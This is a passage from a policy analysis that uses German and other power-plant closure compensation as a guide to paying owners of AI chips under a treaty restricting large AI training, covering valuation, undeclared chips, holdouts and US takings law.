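Germans mostly support the coal exit but are less happy with how the government designed it. Clean Energy Wire reports that 77.7 percent endorsed the exit in an RWI survey. When the market research company EuPD Research surveyed 500 households, 74 percent at least partly agreed that they were disappointed with the decisions in the coal exit plan (Clean Energy Wire's *Most Germans think coal exit will lead to higher electricity prices*). The polling company forsa (2020) surveyed 1,018 adults in October 2020, and only a third wanted to keep 2038 as the end date.

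Those results do not show whether people objected to the payments. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen came closer to testing this by asking 2,161 Germans about coal exit plans with different end dates, costs and effects on jobs. *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal* (2019) reports that people preferred an exit in 2025 to later dates, but that each additional €10 a year per household reduced support by about seven percentage points. According to Clean Energy Wire, €10 per household is about €400 million a year for the whole country. If the state spread €5.1 billion for owners over ten years, the cost would be about €13 per household a year, which would reduce support by about nine points. This estimate is rough because the survey did not ask about who would receive the money.

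Public acceptance seems to depend heavily on who gets paid. In survey experiments on paying opponents to accept reforms such as a coal exit, people favored payments to individual workers over payments to companies. They objected to payments mainly because they thought it wrong to reward anyone for blocking a beneficial reform, and less because payments might encourage others to do the same. People who supported the reform also tended to support breaking the promise to pay once it had gone through, so an owner who knows this will want a binding contract or the money up front.

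Communities that depend on fossil fuels can support climate policy if it comes with help for them. Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Fossil Fuel communities support climate policy coupled with just transition assistance* describes a survey of 248 people in Appalachia, a US region that produces coal, oil and gas, and 1,001 Americans elsewhere. The survey covered income support, training and relocation, so it is evidence about aid for workers and regions rather than for owners. The German survey similarly found that in coal regions, the prospect of new jobs in low-carbon industries could outweigh concern about job losses.

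### Negotiation, outside review and published figures

A broad negotiation can make opponents share responsibility for a plan. The 2000 nuclear agreement involved only the government and the utilities, and a new government overturned its timetable ten years later. The Coal Commission had a much wider membership. The lignite industry, the unions and the environmental groups all cited its report afterwards, but each could also use it to claim that the government owed them more. A broad panel also has little reason to keep costs down, because its members are mostly spending taxpayers' money.

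The coal commission asked for appropriate compensation based on objective criteria but did not set the amount. FÖS questioned whether the €4.35 billion for lignite met that standard. An outside review can help because the reviewer has no stake in the deal. The European Commission's review put conditions on LEAG's payment but left RWE's unchanged, almost four years after the government had agreed on it. The reviewers asked whether RWE's loss justified the payment, not whether the company would have accepted less.

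Publishing the calculation lets people outside the government find mistakes. Ember could criticize the lignite formula only after Greenpeace had sued for it. If the government had published the formula before agreeing on the sums, the criticism might have changed them instead of discrediting them. In the nuclear settlement, critics could not check the rate because the inputs stayed secret. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since competitors can use plant-level cost data. Publication also cannot satisfy people who oppose any compensation.

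### Whether to pay polluters at all

Opponents of payment argue that owners profited for decades from pollution that harmed other people, and should not get public money for stopping. They also doubt that the payments achieve anything. The FDP, a free-market party then in opposition, called the German payments pointless gifts worth billions because Europe's carbon price was already pushing coal out of the market. Its leader wanted to spend the money on the regions and research instead. Praetorius and colleagues accepted compensation as part of the compromise, but disliked paying for plants that were unprofitable or largely depreciated. They also warned that large payments tied to keeping plants open until the late 2020s could weaken the effect of the carbon price.

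The auctions partly support the FDP's argument, since some owners bid zero to close. But lignite became very profitable in 2022 despite a much higher carbon price, which is evidence against it. A carbon price makes coal less profitable on average but does not guarantee that a plant closes by a certain date.

Defenders of payment say it makes closures faster and more certain. Moorburg stopped selling electricity a month after winning its auction, and the lignite companies gave up their right to sue. The evidence is better for certainty than for speed. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 without paying first, and they stayed closed despite a decade of litigation. RWE later agreed to leave lignite by 2030 without more compensation, though it got other concessions.

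A government confident of its legal position can therefore close plants quickly without an agreement. Payment makes more sense if the owner has a plausible legal claim or the state needs the owner's cooperation. The moral objection still applies in those cases, but the state would be paying to end a dispute or get help, not because the owner deserves a reward.

### Who would need a seat for chips

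None of the consolidation proposals describes a body like the Coal Commission, so the membership suggested here is an inference. Chip owners would need seats because they know what moving a cluster involves, but they should not set their own compensation. They could help decide which losses count, and independent auditors could then calculate the amounts.

Customers would probably care more about access to computing than about cash. A hospital or software company that rents computing needs to know that its programs will keep running during the move and how much the service will cost. The Coal Commission proposed more money to offset electricity prices than to compensate plant owners, which suggests how much influence customers can have if they take part in the negotiations.

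AI workers would need different help than coal workers did. Data centers employ few permanent staff relative to their cost, so aid would be much cheaper than it was for coal. Technicians at a closing site might want jobs at the new one. Researchers whose training runs become illegal could lose their work even if the chips never move, and early retirement would suit very few of them.

Consolidation affects host communities that gain a site as well as those that lose one. A town that loses a data center loses tax revenue and may get no compensation unless the law provides for it, as New Mexico's did at San Juan. A town that receives thousands more chips may get new power lines, higher demand for electricity and tighter security. Garzweiler shows that closing one site early can put more pressure on people who live near another.

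The Coal Commission took seven months to report, and the law took another year and a half. Governments that wanted to stop large training runs could not wait that long. They could register chips and restrict training first, then let a commission work on payments, access and local aid. Owners would have less bargaining power once the restrictions were in place, so an interim payment might be necessary to keep the talks fair.

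Other states would need to see the payments too. Suppose a government pays $20,000 each for 100,000 H100s worth $15,000 each. The extra $500 million would buy 16,000 new H100s at the 2025 price, and a rival could reasonably call that a subsidy for the next generation of chips. The European Commission can investigate such payments in Europe, but the United States and China have no shared authority that could. They could agree on a price for each chip model and age, and let each other's auditors check who was paid and how many chips were handed over. Companies could then keep their costs private, because the price would not depend on them.

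## Where the power-plant cases mislead about AI chips

A government that copied the power-plant schemes exactly would pay some chip owners too much and others too little. It would also overestimate what voluntary payments can achieve. Some differences between chips and power plants make the earlier cases poor guides, while others only change the numbers.

### Chips are in demand

Many German coal plants had poor prospects when their owners agreed to close them. Some owners bid zero, and Vattenfall accepted at most 8 percent of what its Moorburg plant had cost.

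Chip owners were in a much better position in 2026. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22 percent more than a month earlier, according to the Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the newer H200 had risen 160 percent since January, and that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices for selected chips by 17 to 21 percent, its second increase in three months (Gopal and Jayaprakash, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*).

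At such prices, a rack of AI chips in constant use would recover its cost in about a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power supply. Large cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one.

But many customers pay much less than those quotes. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that in September, large cloud companies listed H100s at about $7 to $11 an hour and specialist companies at $2 to $3.50. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) uses a more cautious scenario, in which an eight-chip server costs $285,000, plus 18 percent for networking and storage, and is busy 70 percent of the time. At $3.28 an hour per chip, rental income would take a little over two years to cover that cost, excluding running costs.

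Even on the cautious estimate, a closure auction for chips would attract few bids near zero. In earlier examples, a two-year-old H100 was worth $15,000, on the assumption that computing gets cheaper every year. At September's rent, the chip would earn about that much in a year, so its owner would probably refuse to sell at that price.

But as at Moorburg, owners would compare an offer with future earnings, which could collapse. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost almost $900 billion of market value after their latest results, as investors worried about the cost of AI. A government that based a lump sum on 2026 rents could overpay badly if demand fell.

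### Counting gains as well as losses

Shutting down some chips could make the others more valuable. If customers want the same amount of computing and fewer chips supply it, rental prices rise and the owners of the remaining chips earn more. A company that owns both some of the closed chips and some of the remaining ones may lose little or nothing overall.

Suppose companies A, B and C rent out H100s at $3.28 an hour. Each rented hour costs them 78 cents for space, maintenance and power, and customers rent the chips 70 percent of the time, so a chip earns about $15,300 a year after those costs. The government shuts down 20,000 chips each at A and B, and rents rise by 20 percent.

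| Company | Chips closed | Chips still running | Lost profit, $ million a year | Gain from higher rents, $ million a year | Net result, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80,000 | −307 | +322 | +15 |
| B | 20,000 | 0 | −307 | 0 | −307 |
| C | 0 | 80,000 | 0 | +322 | +322 |

If the government paid for the lost profit on every closed chip, it would owe $613 million a year. Half would go to A, which is already better off. If it subtracted each owner's gains, it would pay only B, at a cost of $307 million a year. C's gain would be enough to cover this cost, and a levy on permitted computing could collect part of that gain. If rents rose by only 10 percent, A would lose $146 million a year overall and should receive that amount.

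Rents could also fall, because a training ban would remove a large source of demand and leave the chips used for training to compete for other work. In that case, A would lose money on the chips it kept as well as on those it had to shut down.

A government would struggle to tell which price changes its policy had caused. H100 rents rose 22 percent in a month without any government order. At the August rent of $2.69, B's loss would have been $234 million a year instead of $307 million. The government could average rents over several months before the announcement, but it would still have to guess how rents would have moved afterwards without the policy.

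### A chip that cannot train can still earn money

Most closed coal plants had no other use, but a chip that may not train new models can still run finished ones for customers, which is called inference. The owner's loss is therefore a difference between two uses:

loss = earnings with training allowed − earnings from the best permitted use

No public figures show this difference for a single chip, but Anthropic's accounts show how one large AI developer divides its computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion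 on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference.

A training ban would free two-thirds of this computing. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could sell them some of the freed capacity. In the first half of 2026, computing for customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion of revenue, or $6.84 per dollar spent. The freed computing would cover its own cost if it earned 15 percent as much per dollar, before marketing and partners' fees. Prices would fall if every developer sold its freed capacity, but nobody knows by how much.

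The loss also depends on what the ban covers. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small fraction of developers' spending on research computing. A ban on the largest runs alone would therefore directly stop little of this work. The MIRI treaty would affect much more of it, because it also restricts research into better training methods.

The company that loses most may not own the chips. Cloud companies can profit whether their customers run the newest model or an older one, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*, and Epoch AI reports that the leading laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing. But a developer that rents its chips would still owe the rent after a ban. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives,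 more than twice its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. A payment per chip would go to the cloud company, even though the developer had lost more. If the developer then went bankrupt, the cloud company would share the loss.

Some owners of large clusters could lose a premium that owners of ordinary chips never earned. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许) reports a claim by analysts that Elon Musk rents the Colossus cluster to Anthropic at three to four times the market price. If a chip in such a cluster earned $9.84 an hour before a ban and $3.28 afterwards, its owner would lose two-thirds of the revenue. The claim is second-hand, and Anthropic may be paying for quick access to computing rather than specifically for training.

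Alberta's formula would probably overcompensate chip owners for the partial loss caused by a training ban. It deducted only 10 or 20 percent from a plant's book value, and chips might keep far more than that share of their value under a ban. The Dutch court's approach would suit chips better, because the judges considered what Uniper could still do with the whole site.

### The sums are much larger

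Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion as of late October. The table compares this with what Germany agreed to pay plant owners, converted at $1.18 per euro.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Nuclear settlement of 2021 | 2.9 |
| Lignite payments, maximum | 5.1 |
| Seven hard-coal auctions | 0.8–0.9 |
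| All German payments to owners | 8.8–8.9 |
| 1 percent of the four companies' plans for 2026 | 7.2–7.4 |

One percent of the four companies' planned spending is about two and a half times the nuclear settlement. In less than five days, they plan to spend as much as all three German programs combined.

Germany could pay its plant owners from the federal budget without much effect on other spending, but buying all the world's advanced AI chips would be far more expensive. There are about 20.2 million of them, and at $15,000 each they would cost $303 billion, roughly 34 times the total compensation for the German plants. This figure is rough because the chips differ widely and many would cost more at 2026 rents.

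Payments on the German scale could still cover narrower losses. If a million H100s had to move and each was out of service for three weeks, the owners would lose about $0.9 billion in earnings and would also have to pay for transport and hosting. Buying 200,000 chips from small owners at $15,000 each would cost $3 billion, about as much as the nuclear settlement.

Permission to keep operating would be worth more to the largest companies than any likely payment, but they may need cash more than their size suggests. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, they took in $36.4 billion more than they spent. Companies that borrow to buy chips are less able to absorb a sudden loss of income.

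### Owners can move chips without telling anyone

German officials knew where every power plant was and who owned it, and no owner could take a plant abroad, so the officials only had to pay for closure. A payment for chips also has to give owners a reason to report them.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well governments could enforce an AI agreement. They expect most existing computing capacity to come under control because its owners declare it. If smaller clusters became dangerous, enforcement would fail first at finding undeclared capacity. They cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Smaller companies known to Epoch own some of the rest, but between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

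A simple formula shows how large a reward an owner would need. Let p be the probability that inspectors find undeclared chips. An owner who cares only about money will declare them if:

reward ≥ (1 − p) × profit from not declaring − p × penalty

Suppose an owner that doesn't declare its chips would make $1 million if inspectors missed them and pay a $1 million penalty if inspectors found them. If the chance of being found is 30 percent, the reward for declaring must be at least $400,000. If the chance is 50 percent or more, the penalty is enough without a reward. Rewards therefore matter mainly for small owners, who are harder to find.

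The reward should fall over time so that owners gain nothing by waiting. Inspectors should count the chips before the government pays. Governments would also have to coordinate their prices, because owners could ship chips to whichever country paid the most.

Contract terms like Alberta's audits and repayment rules would bind only owners who come forward. A government would need inspections and penalties for the rest, and might have to promise not to prosecute people who declared chips that had entered the country illegally.

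### A few missing clusters can matter

Climate policy can succeed gradually. If 40 of 41 German coal plants close, emissions fall by almost as much as if all 41 had closed. Nuclear closures also bring gradual benefits, since each one removes the risk of an accident at that reactor.

An agreement to stop dangerous AI training might fail because of a single cluster. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand H100s are about 0.005 percent of 20.2 million chips, but by MIRI's estimate they could reach the treaty's training limit in 12 days.

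The last owners to agree can demand much more than their chips are worth if the agreement cannot work without those chips. Other owners may hold out too if they see this succeed. Germany's auctions could tolerate some refusals because other closures helped make up for them. Chip consolidation cannot rely on volunteers in the same way, and Scher and colleagues expect some actors to refuse.

The German cases also suggest how to deal with owners who hold out. The government could close hard-coal plants by order when too few owners bid, and it could have imposed a closure schedule if the lignite talks had failed. A similar law for chips would pay every owner by the same published formula and let the state order the transfer of any chips not handed over voluntarily. Owners who held out would then be paid no more than the others.

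Such a law works only inside a country, so a state outside the agreement could still ask for a high price to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such states security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, with sanctions if necessary. None of the power-plant cases shows what that would cost.

The number of clusters that need consolidating could also grow. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a certain model takes 1,000 H100s today, it would take about 330 next year and 37 in three years. A government might therefore have to extend consolidation to owners who had bought no new chips. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but a government that expected them to work only partly would need to budget for several rounds of compensation.

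Partial consolidation would still be useful because it would leave fewer companies able to train a dangerous model, and those that remained would probably take longer. The 12-day estimate also assumes an efficient cluster with good connections between chips and a team that knows how to use it. But a government could not judge its progress only by the percentage of chips it had bought, as Germany could by the megawatts of coal power it had closed.

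### One country's law and budget

Most power-plant cases involved one government, its courts, and its taxpayers or customers. An AI agreement would require several countries to act at about the same time, under different constitutions.

American law distinguishes sharply between seizing goods and restricting their use. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court found a taking where raisin growers had to give up 47 percent of their crop in one year, even though they kept a right to any profit from the sale of those raisins. An order to hand chips over to the government would probably be a taking too, even if the owner kept a share of later earnings.

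American courts usually judge limits on the use of property under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let a railroad company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the rule cost the company, how far it upset reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of government action it was. The Court found no taking. The company could still run the station, and it could transfer unused building rights to nearby sites, somewhat as German utilities could transfer electricity volumes.

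A training ban that left a company free to serve customers would resemble *Penn Central*, so the company might get no compensation. Courts might rule differently if the ban made a cluster almost worthless. But the company could still lose, because the Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules may sometimes make them worthless.

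*Horne* also makes it harder to subtract an owner's gains from its compensation. The government argued that the raisin growers had benefited from the higher prices the program created. The majority refused to deduct that benefit from the raisins' market value, though three justices would have allowed the calculation. If the United States seized chips, it might therefore have to pay company A for all 20,000 chips even though A had gained overall. The government could try to recover the gain through a levy or subtract it in a voluntary contract.

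The countries would also have to decide who pays. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If each government paid the owners on its own territory, American taxpayers would bear a large part of the cost of an agreement meant to protect everyone. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget, but the draft does not specify how they would divide the cost of compensating owners. An international levy would be harder to collect than Missouri's charge, because computing has no captive customers.

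National law would still matter, because the treaty would bind governments, which would then have to impose the obligations on their own companies. The German experience suggests keeping the closure order separate from the payment rules, since Germany's reactors stayed closed while parliament and the courts spent ten years on compensation. If a chip order took effect only after the compensation law, one missed deadline could put a country in breach of the treaty.

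### Bringing chips back

Germany could return the Heyden and Mehrum coal plants to the market because a plant in reserve loses little value in a year or two. A chip becomes outdated even in storage, and at the rate assumed for notice periods it would lose half its earning power in two years.

Some relocations might be temporary. According to If Anyone Builds It, better security features on chips could allow remote monitoring after about two to five years of development. Owners might then take their chips back to their own buildings, but by that time the chips would have lost much of their value. A promise to return stored chips is therefore poor compensation, and the government should pay for the years in which owners could not use them.

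A quick return to service can also be dangerous, because a country that left an AI agreement could restart its chips and train a prohibited model before others could respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue to use existing models. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries destroyed their chips and dismantled the supply chain.

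Destroying chips alone would delay their replacement much less than demolishing a power plant does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so the chips added that year had about twice the capacity of all the chips that existed when it began. As long as the factories kept running, a country with access to their output could replace its chips fairly quickly. A government should not pay extra for destruction unless the agreement also controls new production.

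The decision to store or destroy chips should come before the price is set, because the owner gives up more if there is no chance of getting them back.

### Why the comparison is still useful

Arms control treaties offer little guidance on compensating private owners, though they may seem a closer precedent for an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out thousands of warheads each. The governments already owned those weapons, so they did not have to settle claims from companies or their lenders. Power-plant closures involved lawful private investments that governments had often encouraged.

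The power-plant cases also differ from one another. Reactors, lignite plants with their own mines and independent hard-coal plants had different owners, risks and remaining lives, so problems that occurred in several of these settings are less likely to be peculiar to electricity. In both Texas and Germany, for example, owners and governments disagreed for years about future earnings, which are no easier to predict for chips.

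The comparison is least reliable for predicting prices or arguing that payments alone will bring in enough chips. It is more useful for writing the rules of a compensation program. Officials still need to choose a valuation date, decide which losses count, prevent double payment and give owners a way to challenge mistakes. The power-plant cases show what happened when governments left these matters unclear, and a government can learn from that even if its prices differ.
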